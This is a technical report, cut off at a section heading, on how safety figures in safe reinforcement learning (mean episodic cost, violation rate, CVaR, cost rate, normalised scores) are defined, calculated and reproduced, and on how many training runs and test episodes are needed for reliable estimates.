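# Reproducing numerical safety results in reinforcement learning, and what papers must report

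## What a safety figure in reinforcement learning is, and what it means to reproduce one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used it to play Go and StarCraft, control robots and tune large language models. Because the program learns by trying things out, it will sometimes try harmful things, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for training methods that keep the harm within bounds. Papers in this field support their claims with numbers, such as the average number of collisions per test drive or the share of drives that go badly wrong. Other researchers can rely on such a number only if they can obtain it too, which depends on many choices that cannot be inferred from the number alone.

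### A robot, a goal and some hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. In one of them, a small robot moves on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and one for driving forwards and backwards. A circle marks the goal. When the robot reaches it, a new goal appears somewhere else. Other circles mark hazard zones, which do not stop the robot, so it can take a short cut through them.

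At each time step, the policy turns the robot's sensor readings into a movement, and the simulator then returns a reward and a cost. The policy is the rule by which the trained agent chooses its actions, usually a neural network. The reward is larger when the robot moves towards the goal or reaches it. The cost is 1 if the robot is in a hazard zone at that step and 0 if it is not. An episode is one complete attempt, from reset to end. Here it lasts 1,000 steps, and the simulator rearranges the floor before each one. The episodic cost is the sum of the costs in an episode, so a robot with an episodic cost of 40 spent 40 of its 1,000 steps in hazard zones.

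A training run trains a policy once from scratch. For this robot, a run took ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that initialises the program's random number generator and so influences the network's starting values, the floor layouts and the moves the robot tries. Researchers normally do several runs with different seeds; Ray and colleagues did three. The program can also save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints. The cost a paper reports for a method therefore comes from particular checkpoints of particular runs, and other checkpoints or runs could have given a different figure.

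Ray and colleagues keep cost separate from reward, instead of subtracting a penalty for each step in a hazard, because, they argue, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to drive through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A cost limit, written d, specifies the requirement directly. They set d = 25, which means the robot may be in hazard zones for an average of at most 25 steps per episode.

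The standard formal model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, τ is the course of one episode under that policy, and r and c are the reward and the cost at step t, up to the last step T. The return is the sum of the rewards, and 𝔼 is the expected value, or the average over infinitely many episodes. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost per episode is at most d. Many training programs use a Lagrangian method, which penalises cost by a multiplier. The multiplier is raised when cost is over the limit and lowered when cost is under it.

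### What "safe" can mean

The limit in the formula applies to the average cost, so it allows different distributions of cost across episodes. For example, two robots could each have a mean episodic cost of 20. One spends 20 steps in a hazard zone in every episode. The other stays out of hazard zones in four episodes out of five and spends 100 steps in a hazard zone in the fifth. With d = 25, both are safe by the CMDP formula.

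Under other definitions, one robot can pass while the other fails. Wachi, Shen and Sui's *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes seven ways researchers have written the safety constraint. One requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the limit with probability 1; the steady robot passes and the erratic one fails. Another caps the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode. With a cap of 30%, the erratic robot passes, since it enters a hazard zone in 20% of episodes, and the steady one fails. A third applies the limit to each step separately, and both robots fail if that limit is zero.

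The probability that an episode enters an unsafe state at least once is at most the expected number of steps it spends in unsafe states. A low enough mean cost therefore guarantees that most episodes have no unsafe steps. This bound is informative only when the mean is below 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway. A limit of 25 is too high for the bound to guarantee that any episodes are free of unsafe steps.

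In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use a much stricter standard, requiring the system to stay inside the safe region at every step, from every starting state of interest. They prove that their method meets this standard, assuming the program knows exactly how the system moves. They object that a policy trained against an average cost may do well in tests and still fail catastrophically in use. A reader who sees only the word "safe" cannot tell which standard a policy met, and a second team might well test it against a different one.

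### Four kinds of safety figure

Researchers obtain safety figures in four main ways:

- They measure them in simulation, by letting a policy act for many episodes and recording the costs. The mean episodic cost is one such figure. Others are the violation rate, which is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, and the cost rate, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps.
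- They estimate them from recorded data. Where it would be dangerous to try out a new policy, as in medicine, researchers take records of decisions made under another policy and estimate how the new one would have performed. This is off-policy evaluation. For the robot, the records might be logs of a person steering it.
- They compute them exactly from a model. Given every state the robot can be in, and the probability of each move from one state to the next, a program can calculate the chance of ever entering a hazard zone without simulating a single episode. Chance variation between samples disappears, but mistakes in the model or the program do not.
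- They count them in the outputs of language models. Developers use reinforcement learning to make these models more helpful and less harmful. A researcher collects a model's answers, and a judge, which is another model or a program, decides which of them count as misbehaviour.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Suppose a paper reports a mean episodic cost of 22 for the robot, and a second group wants to check it. The group could recompute the mean from the published episode records, or test the published checkpoint again. It could rerun the original training code, with either the original seeds or fresh ones. It could also write its own program using only the description in the paper. These checks establish very different things, and scientists have never agreed on what to call them.

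*Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traced the phrase "reproducible research" to a 1992 conference paper from the group of Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild an article's figures with a single command. In 2006 Peng and colleagues, writing about epidemiology, used "replication" for a different practice, running independent studies with new data. A 2009 machine learning workshop paper by Drummond swapped the meanings of the two terms with little justification, and a number of authors followed. Political scientists had long used "replication" for both.

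The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, adopted the swapped meanings of "reproducible" and "replicable" in 2016. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that it switched them back to match usage outside computing. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) had already adopted the older meanings. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate scheme for machine learning, which reserves "replicable" for work with new data and calls a result "robust" if it holds when the code is rewritten.

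| Who uses the words | Original code and data | New code or new data |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout, Peng, National Academies, ACM since 2020 | reproduction | replication |
| Drummond, ACM from 2016 to 2020 | replication | reproduction |
| Pineau and colleagues | reproducible | replicable (new data), robust (new code), generalisable (both) |

In this report, a team repeats a result when it runs its own work again. Other people reproduce the result when they obtain the same figure from the original code and data, and replicate it when they reach a consistent result with newly written code, new runs or new data. In the robot example, recomputing the mean from the records and retraining with the original code and seeds are both reproductions. Retraining with fresh seeds and writing a new program are both replications. A new test of the published checkpoint is a reproduction if it uses the original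 test episodes and a replication if it draws new ones.

The National Academies expect a reproduced figure to have nearly identical digits to the original in many cases, but they expect a replicated figure only to be consistent with the original, given the uncertainty in both studies. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* allowed figures to differ within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, as long as the differences did not change the paper's main claims.

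Reproducing a reinforcement learning result digit for digit is difficult because the program generates its own data as it trains. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with a Lagrangian method, with and without hints from a model that matches images to text. One of their simulators, Bullet Safety-Gym, does not restore the same starting positions when given the same seed, so nobody can rerun those test episodes exactly. In another simulator, a racing task, they ran five pairs of identically configured training runs. Return differed by as much as 47% within a pair, and in four of the five pairs one run had more than twice the cost of the other at some point in training.

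### Why safety figures are harder to reproduce than average scores

Return and cost both vary from run to run, but an added difficulty with safety figures is that unsafe events can be rare. The robot earns some reward in nearly every episode, so each episode adds information about its average score, while most episodes may contain no unsafe event at all. If a policy fails badly once in a thousand episodes, a test of 100 episodes will show no failure about nine times out of ten. Two careful groups could test the same policy and report failure rates of 0% and 1%. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, Tetteh and Fleming tested each training run on 50 episodes, so a single episode moved the reported rate by two percentage points.

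When unsafe events occur, a few episodes can account for much of the cost. In a Bullet task close to the running example, a car had to reach a goal among eight puddles and a moving box, with a cost limit of 25. The policy from one training run had a mean cost of 31.5 over 200 test episodes, so it failed the CMDP test, although only 18% of the episodes exceeded the limit. The 23 worst episodes each had a cost above 100 and together made up over a third of the total. If about thirteen of those episodes had had zero cost, the policy would have passed. The mean and the violation rate can also rank policies differently. On the same task, one run had a mean of 30.5 and a violation rate of 16.5%, while another had a lower mean of 26.0 but a slightly higher violation rate of 17.0%.

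Safety results are also judged against a cost limit. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. With a limit of 25, a rise in mean cost from 24 to 26 therefore changes an agent from "safe" to "unsafe", while a change of the same size in return would only shift its score. Three runs of one method on the racing task, which had this limit, ended training with mean costs of 23.2, 44.2 and 24.1. Two runs pass narrowly and one fails by a wide margin, as does their average of 30.5. None of the cars in later tests finished even the first stage of the track, so a low cost there may mean little more than that the car hardly moved. The gap between runs was much larger on the middle difficulty level of MetaDrive, where four runs of the plain Lagrangian method had mean costs between 193 and 255, and a fifth, which differed only in its seed, had a mean cost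 of 17.

Some evidence suggests that mean cost can be steadier than reward. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tried many training settings for three standard methods and found that cost mostly stayed close to the limit while reward varied widely. But a Lagrangian method steers cost towards the limit, where a small error can change whether a policy appears to meet it. Close agreement between a few runs does not prove much either. On two *CRAX* tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so they gave a narrower margin of error for the final score than all 20 did.

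A replication may find a different safety figure even when it uses the same method, as Tetteh and Fleming discovered by accident. On the hardest MetaDrive level, their method reduced the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit from 31.6% to 19.4%, averaged over ten training runs. They had also trained five more runs to test a modification, but it never took effect, so these runs used the same method. The rate in these runs was 27.6%, so a group that had trained only these five would have reported a reduction of 4 percentage points instead of 12. Tetteh and Fleming still consider the direction of the improvement detectable, because their 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values based on the ten runs of each method, goes from a reduction of 3.2 percentage points to one of 21.8 and so excludes zero. They treat the size of the improvement as imprecise.

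## How safety figures are calculated from episode records

A simulator's log has one row for each time step. For the robot among the hazard zones, each row records the training run, checkpoint, episode, step, reward and cost. Ten test episodes of 1,000 steps each produce 10,000 rows, which a paper might report as a single number, such as a mean cost of 24. Calculating that number involves several choices, some of which can change the result from a pass to a fail.

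### From steps to episodes

Researchers must first choose what one unit of cost represents. In some Safety Gym tasks, the robot can knock into a fragile object while in a hazard zone. The software logs a cost for each kind of hazard and an overall cost, which is either the sum of these or 1 whenever any of them is above zero. Ray and colleagues use the second version, so a step with both hazards has an overall cost of 1 rather than 2. In the goal task of *CRAX*, the cost of being in a hazard zone rises from zero at the edge to its full value at the centre. Both papers set the cost limit d to 25, which means 25 unsafe steps in Safety Gym but not in *CRAX*.

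The cost of episode i is the sum over its steps:

$$C_i=\sum_{t=0}^{T_i} c_{i,t}$$

An episode that ends early has fewer steps in which to collect cost. Safety Gym episodes always last 1,000 steps, but in *CRAX* an episode ends when a walking robot falls over. A robot that falls after 100 steps may therefore have a lower episodic cost than one that walks carefully to the end.

### Ten episodes and five figures

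Given N test episodes, the mean episodic cost and the violation rate are

$$\hat J_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i,\qquad \hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C_i>d]$$

The term in bold is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. A catastrophe rate has the same form as a violation rate but uses a multiple m of the limit:

$$\hat K_m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C_i>m\,d]$$

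Researchers have no agreed value for m. Tetteh and Fleming's MetaDrive figures used m = 4.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. To find it for the worst share α, a researcher sorts the episodes by cost, with the highest, C₍₁₎, first, and averages the first αN of them:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} C_{(i)}$$

This version works when αN is a whole number. Otherwise the last episode counts in part.

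Suppose the limit is 25 and, of ten test episodes, nine have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 150.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost | (9 × 10 + 150) / 10 | 24 |
| Violation rate | 1 episode of 10 above 25 | 10% |
| Catastrophe rate, m = 4 | 1 episode of 10 above 100 | 10% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 150 / 1 | 150 |
| CVaR, worst half | (150 + 4 × 10) / 5 | 38 |

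The policy is safe by the CMDP formula because its average cost of 24 is below the limit of 25. The nine low-cost episodes are a combined 135 units under the limit, which offsets the 125 units by which the high-cost episode exceeds it. The policy would fail if the same limit applied to the average cost of the worst half or the worst tenth of episodes.

CVaR needs a careful definition. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) defines it as the average of all outcomes at or above a threshold, the cost at which the cumulative distribution reaches 1 − α. In the example, 90% of episodes cost 10 or less, so the threshold for the worst tenth is 10. Every episode costs at least 10, so the CVaR is the average of all episodes, 24, instead of the average of the worst tenth, 150. The two definitions agree when costs vary smoothly, but they can differ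 when many episodes have the same cost, which is common when cost is a count of steps. Papers also differ in whether they label the worst tenth 0.1 or 0.9. Eckel and colleagues report the worst half, which is labelled 0.5 either way.

### Cost over the whole of training

The figures above describe a trained policy and leave out the harm done during training, which matters if the robot learns in the real world. The cost rate, ρ_c = (total training cost) / (training steps), measures that harm. A robot that spent 250,000 of its ten million training steps in hazard zones has a cost rate of 0.025.

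Ray and colleagues call their choice of the cost rate, ρ_c, "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defend it. A lower cost rate directly means that fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. It is also easy to relate to the cost limit, d. If T is the average episode length, the average training episode stayed within the limit when ρ_c × T ≤ d. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the target is a cost rate of 0.025 or less. They also want the measure to cover everything the agent did in training, not just its behaviour in separate tests.

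They chose to count all costs, including those within the limit, because they reasoned that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. This fits badly with their argument elsewhere in the paper for preferring constraints, which is that below some point, reducing the cost further usually makes a system no safer in any useful sense. If that is right, a run that always stays at a cost of 5 is no better than one that always stays at 25, although its cost rate is a fifth as high.

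Proponents of the cost rate concede that it has two weaknesses. A run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly preferable. And in a very long run, high costs at the start can have little effect on the rate.

*CRAX* counts only the excess over the limit. Its cumulative violation is

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

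where Ĉ(t) is the policy's episodic cost after t training steps, and training goes from step T₀ to step T₁. A value of 0.5 means that, averaged over training, the policy's cost was above the limit by half the limit. Three invented runs with a limit of 25 show how the two measures differ:

| Episodic cost during training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0 for half of training, 50 for the other half | 0.025 | 0.5 |
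| Always 5 | 0.005 | 0 |

The first two runs have the same cost rate, and the first and third have the same cumulative violation. Readers can tell all three apart if a paper reports both figures.

### Safety Gym's normalised scores

Some tasks are harder or more dangerous than others, so averaging raw returns and costs over tasks would give some tasks far more weight. Ray and colleagues therefore divide by reference values. These come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method, which they ran with no information about cost. For a training run on task E, with return J_r, mean episodic cost J_c and cost rate ρ_c, the normalised return, violation and cost rate are

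$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{E}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\;J_c^{E}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{E}}$$

The values marked E are PPO's on the same task, and ε = 10⁻⁶ prevents division by zero. The reference return and cost are averaged over the last five epochs of PPO's training to reduce noise. The reference cost rate is the value at the end of training, because that value already covers the whole run.

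The scores are then averaged over tasks and training runs. A method passes if its average violation is zero, or close enough for noise to explain the difference. Among methods that pass, one beats another if it has both a higher normalised return and a lower normalised cost rate. If each is better on one measure, the protocol does not rank them.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, defines "normalised cost" differently. It divides cost by the limit, so anything up to 1 is a pass. On its version of the robot's task, PPO had a mean cost of 48.20 and a Lagrangian method had one of 37.62. The limit is 25, so the paper reports the Lagrangian method's normalised cost as 37.62 / 25, or 1.50. The Safety Gym formula gives 12.62 / 23.20, or 0.54. A reader who took 0.54 for a fraction of the limit would conclude that the method had passed, when its cost was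 50% over the limit.

The 0.54 also depends on how well somebody trained PPO. If another team's PPO had a mean cost of 35 on this task, the same Lagrangian method would have a normalised violation of 1.26. On two tasks in *CRAX*, even PPO stays within the limit, so the denominator would be ε, and exceeding the limit by one unit would give a score of one million. The formula therefore suits only tasks on which an unconstrained agent is clearly unsafe.

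The result also depends on the order of operations. The violation formula sets negative values to zero in each run before averaging across runs, so a run below the limit cannot offset one above it. Tetteh and Fleming's three racing runs had mean costs of 23.2, 44.2 and 24.1. The average of these costs exceeds the limit of 25 by 5.5, but the average of the three separate excesses (0, 19.2 and 0) is 6.4.

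Finally, the average depends on which tasks are included. Ray and colleagues recommend six tasks for teams that cannot run all eighteen. One of their Lagrangian methods has an average normalised return of 0.38 on the six and 0.24 on the eighteen.

### Consecutive unsafe steps

None of these figures depends on the order of the unsafe steps within an episode. The episode with a cost of 150 could be one long stay in a hazard zone or 150 separate touches of its edge. Eckel and colleagues argue that the long stay is worse because it would do more harm in practice and because the robot learns less from it than from brief crossings, which show more exactly where the boundary lies. They illustrate this with two paths of similar total cost, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row.

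Their metric, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), starts from the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each episode:

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{n_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\mathrm{MCC}_D\right]$$

Here D is a batch of episodes that the agent collects before its policy changes, n is the length of the longest unsafe series in episode τ, and l is the length of that episode. The calculation has five steps:

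1. Choose a part of training. Eckel and colleagues divide it into thirds, because they expect most exploration in the first.
2. For each episode in that part, find the longest unsafe series and divide it by the episode's length.
3. Keep the highest of these values in each batch.
4. Choose a risk level α and keep only that share of the batches, taking those with the highest values.
5. Average the values that remain.

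If the costly episode in the example contains 150 unsafe steps in a row, the ten episodes together have an MCC of 0.15. If no two unsafe steps in any of the episodes are adjacent, the MCC is 0.001. All five figures in the earlier table are the same in both cases.

The EMCC suits hazards whose harm builds up over time, such as heat or radiation, but is less suited to collisions, where the first step may do all the damage. It also depends on batch size, because the highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value. Suppose one episode in ten has an unsafe series covering half its length and the others have none. With one episode per batch, the EMCC is 0.05. With ten per batch, about 65% of batches contain at least one such episode, and the EMCC is 0.33, although the robot behaves the same way. On their own test task, Eckel and colleagues trained two methods with ten episodes per epoch and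 three with one. If each epoch is a batch, the metric puts the first two at a disadvantage.

### Discounted and undiscounted cost

In reinforcement learning theory, authors often multiply a reward or cost t steps into the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This keeps infinite sums finite and gives early events more weight. The discounted version of the safety constraint is

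$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}c_t\right]\le d$$

The effect on the figure is large. Take a robot with an expected cost of 0.025 at every step of a 1,000-step episode. Its undiscounted cost is 25. With γ = 0.99 it is

$$0.025\times\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99}\approx 2.5$$

Under a discounted limit of 25, the same robot could have an expected cost of 0.25 at every step, which amounts to 250 unsafe steps per episode. The discounted cost also depends on when the unsafe steps occur. If the robot spends the first 25 steps in a hazard zone and is safe afterwards, its discounted cost is about 22. If it spends only the last 25 steps there, its discounted cost is about 0.001. Discounted and undiscounted costs are closer in short episodes. With 50 steps and an expected cost of 0.1 at each, the undiscounted cost is 5 and the discounted cost is 3.95.

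Ray and colleagues avoid the problem by writing their constraint without discounting and measuring undiscounted cost. Other papers define safety by one quantity but measure the other. *CRAX* defines a safe policy as one whose expected discounted cost is at most d from every starting state. In its experiments, a policy counts as safe if its undiscounted cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. The paper calls these averages empirical estimates of the expected discounted cost. Its Lagrangian methods raise the multiplier while episodic cost is over the limit, so training does not follow the written constraint either.

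Ji and colleagues also define the constraint in terms of discounted cost, and they use the same symbol for the costs in their results. Their settings include a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 25. With this discount factor, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to no more than 100, but some of the reported costs are above 900, so the results are almost certainly undiscounted. Eckel and colleagues use one symbol for both the expected discounted cost and the average sum of costs in an episode.

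Since costs are never negative, a policy's undiscounted cost is at least as high as its discounted cost. The tests in these papers are therefore stricter than the average-cost constraints they replace, and no policy passes because of the mismatch. But a new program written from the formula would produce results that look like a failed replication. With γ = 0.99 and d = 25, it would accept a policy with 250 unsafe steps spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, or one with about 860 if they all came at the end.

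### Which episodes and which actions

Some papers calculate mean episodic cost from training episodes, and others from separate test episodes. Ray and colleagues record it throughout training. *CRAX* tests the final policy on 128 new episodes. Eckel and colleagues use 100, but calculate EMCC and cost rate from training. The two methods can give different costs for the same agent because the policy keeps changing during training, so an average over the last few epochs mixes several policies.

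The agent also acts differently in training than in tests. Its network usually outputs an average action and a spread, and the program uses them to draw the actual action at random, which helps the robot find new behaviour. In tests, many researchers switch the randomness off and use the average action, as Yun and colleagues do for their own method. Suppose the robot's average path passes just outside a hazard zone, and random variation carries it inside on 30 of 1,000 steps. Its cost is 30 with random actions and 0 without them, so with a limit of 25 it fails the test with random actions and passes the one without. Removing the randomness can also raise the cost, if the average path crosses the edge of a zone that random actions sometimes miss.

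Researchers must also say which parts of the system count as the policy. Yun and colleagues add a final layer that replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. In their flying-robot task, every episode was safe with this layer in place, and no episode was safe when they removed it after training.

### Which checkpoint

If a training run saves a hundred checkpoints, each one has its own cost. Researchers can report the cost of the last checkpoint, average the costs over the final part of training, or choose one checkpoint and report its cost.

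Using the last checkpoint is the simplest rule to repeat, but the result can depend on luck. Under a Lagrangian method, cost tends to swing around the limit, and training may stop at a high or a low point. Ji and colleagues found larger swings with a standard Lagrangian method than with a method that corrects each update to respect the constraint. Averaging over checkpoints smooths out the swings. *CRAX* averages return over the last 10% of training in one of its measures, although its main results come from the final policy. However, an average over checkpoints doesn't describe any single policy that someone could use.

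Picking a checkpoint is the riskiest option. A natural rule is to take the checkpoint with the highest return among those whose measured cost is within the limit, but this favours checkpoints whose measured cost is too low by chance. Suppose the limit is 25, twenty checkpoints all have a true mean cost of 27, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. Each checkpoint then has about a 31% chance of a measured cost within the limit. The chance that at least one of the twenty passes is over 99.9%, so the team would almost certainly report a safe policy even though every checkpoint's true mean cost exceeds the limit.

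Picking a checkpoint is legitimate if the team then tests it on new episodes and reports only the new result. A team reproducing that result also needs to know the selection rule, the number of checkpoints compared and the number of episodes behind each measurement. Selecting by return alone introduces a different bias. Return and safety cost usually rise together in these tasks, so the chosen checkpoint will tend to be one of the more dangerous ones.

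### At the limit or below it

The CMDP formula allows a cost equal to the limit, but the test in *CRAX* requires a cost below it. The difference rarely matters for an average, which is seldom exactly 25, but it can matter when counting episodes. In the ten-episode example, one episode has a cost of exactly 150, which is six times the limit. The catastrophe rate for m = 6 is therefore 0% if an episode must exceed 150 and 10% if it only has to reach it.

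No cost is below zero, so the strict version cannot be satisfied when the limit is zero. Yun and colleagues used a limit of zero for two of the methods they compared with their own, so only the non-strict version makes sense for those two.

Rounding can also hide whether a cost is within the limit. Ji and colleagues report costs as multiples of the limit, to two decimal places, and one of their entries is 1.00. If the limit is 25, costs of 24.9 and 25.1 would both round to that value.

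### Pooling episodes or averaging over runs

Most papers use several training runs of each method, and the results have to be combined. One way is to pool the episodes from all the runs, giving each episode the same weight. The other is to calculate a figure for each run and then average those figures. For a mean cost, the two results are equal if every run has the same number of episodes. If one run has 100 episodes with a mean cost of 10 and another has 20 with a mean cost of 100, the pooled mean is 25 and the average over runs is 55. Such differences can easily arise with training data, where runs have equal numbers of steps but unequal numbers of episodes.

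Pooling episodes and averaging across runs can give different CVaRs even when the runs are the same size. In a variation on the ten-episode example, nine training runs have a cost of 10 in every episode and one has a cost of 150 in every episode. Pooling the episodes gives a CVaR of 150, because the worst tenth of them all come from the bad run. Calculating each run's CVaR first and then averaging gives 24.

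Yun and colleagues' results show this effect. They trained each method ten times, tested each run on 1,000 episodes, and reported both the share of all episodes that were safe and the interquartile mean of the runs, an average that leaves out roughly the best and worst quarters. On their lane-keeping task, constrained policy optimisation was safe in 64.2% of all episodes, but its interquartile mean was higher, at 73.7%. A Lagrangian method was safe in 30.0% of all episodes, but its interquartile mean was lower, at 16.7%. Three runs that were always safe and seven that never were would give the Lagrangian method's two figures, if the calculation drops two runs at each end.

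Researchers like the interquartile mean because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so one unusual run cannot distort it. In a safety figure, it can therefore hide a rare failure, which may be the result that matters. On the flying task, an agent trained with a large penalty for leaving the safe region was safe in 99.9% of all episodes, but its interquartile mean was 100%.

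## What statistical theory says about how many runs and episodes are needed

If a team tests a policy on 100 episodes and then on another 100, it will get two different mean costs. If it trains the method again with a new seed, the new policy's mean cost may differ even more. Running more test episodes reduces the first kind of variation, but reducing the second requires more training runs.

### Variation between episodes and between runs

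Suppose a team trains a method n times and tests each policy on m episodes. Each policy has a true mean cost, which is its average over infinitely many episodes. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of these true means between runs, and σ_w the standard deviation of cost between episodes of the same policy. If the runs and episodes are independent, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar C)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

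The square root of this is the standard error. With enough runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean. The number of episodes per run appears only in the second term, so the first term remains however long the tests are. For example, if σ_b is 10 and σ_w is 30:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error of the method's mean cost |
|---|---|---|
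| 5 | 100 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 25 | 2.6 |

Evaluating ten times as many episodes per run barely changes the error, while spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 runs cuts it by nearly half.

Variation between runs is irrelevant to a claim about one fixed policy, such as a checkpoint that a company plans to install in a robot without retraining it. The variance is then σ_w²/m. In the example, the standard error falls from 3 with 100 episodes to 0.3 with 10,000. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes only this kind of claim. It compares policies on the same 100 episodes, calculates intervals over those episodes, and does not estimate variation between seeds because eight seeds are too few.

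*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measured variation between runs and between evaluations of the same run when comparing two agents, one with memory and one without, in a grid world. With one evaluation per run, detecting a difference of five percentage points in the final success rate would take 43 runs. With three evaluations per run, it would still take 36, because most of the variation was between runs.

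The choice of the 64 test maps added a third source of uncertainty. Estimating the gap between the agents to within five points takes 21 runs if the claim covers only those maps, but 178 if it covers new ones. With only 64 maps, no number of runs is enough to estimate to within five points how often the agent without memory succeeds on new maps. A safety test that reuses a small set of hazard layouts has the same weakness. Similarly, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a study of language models, acknowledges that its intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

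### When no episode fails

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a policy fails in a share p of episodes, the chance that N independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

After n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is 5.8% after 50 such episodes and 0.3% after 1,000. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 episodes, a team needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure. If one episode fails, the team needs about 47,000 in total, with no second failure.

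Testing the robot among the hazard zones for 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps takes 30 million steps, three times as many as were used to train it. The results also support a claim about only one policy, under conditions like those of the test.

The same formula applies to training runs. If three runs out of three produce safe policies, the upper limit on the share of unsafe runs is 63%. The limit falls to 45% after five runs and 26% after ten, if all of them are safe. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 safe runs. Three training runs therefore provide very little information about how often a method produces an unsafe policy, even if each policy is tested on a million episodes.

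### Intervals for a failure rate

When k of N episodes fail, the estimated rate is p̂ = k/N. The textbook interval is

$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$$

This works badly for rare events. When k is zero the interval has no width, which would imply certainty that the policy never fails.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error at each candidate rate p instead of at p̂. It contains every p for which the observed rate is within z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives

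$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If k failures are observed, its upper end is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, so it tends to be wide. The Wilson interval is usually narrower, but for some true rates it contains the true rate slightly less than 95% of the time.

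| 95% interval | 0 failures in 50 | 1 failure in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.05% to 10.6% |

The upper limit for zero failures is 7.1% here and 5.8% in the earlier calculation. The interval here is two-sided and allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the earlier limit is one-sided and puts the whole 5% at one end. Papers need to specify which they use.

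All three intervals assume independent episodes, but episodes from the same training run share a policy. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control simulated traffic lights, where one pattern of signals causes lasting congestion. They trained each method 50 times and tested each final policy on 50 episodes. One method, a neural network that sees the last four observations, caused the congestion in 41.3% of its 2,500 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. If each policy either always or never caused congestion, the effective sample size would be only 50, and the margin would be about 14 points.

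Corazza and colleagues therefore based the interval for the pooled rate on the variation between runs. They used Wilson intervals only for the share of runs, where each run counts once. In 12 of 50 runs (24%), the same agent caused congestion in most of that run's episodes, which gives a Wilson interval of 14% to 37%.

### Intervals and tests from a few runs

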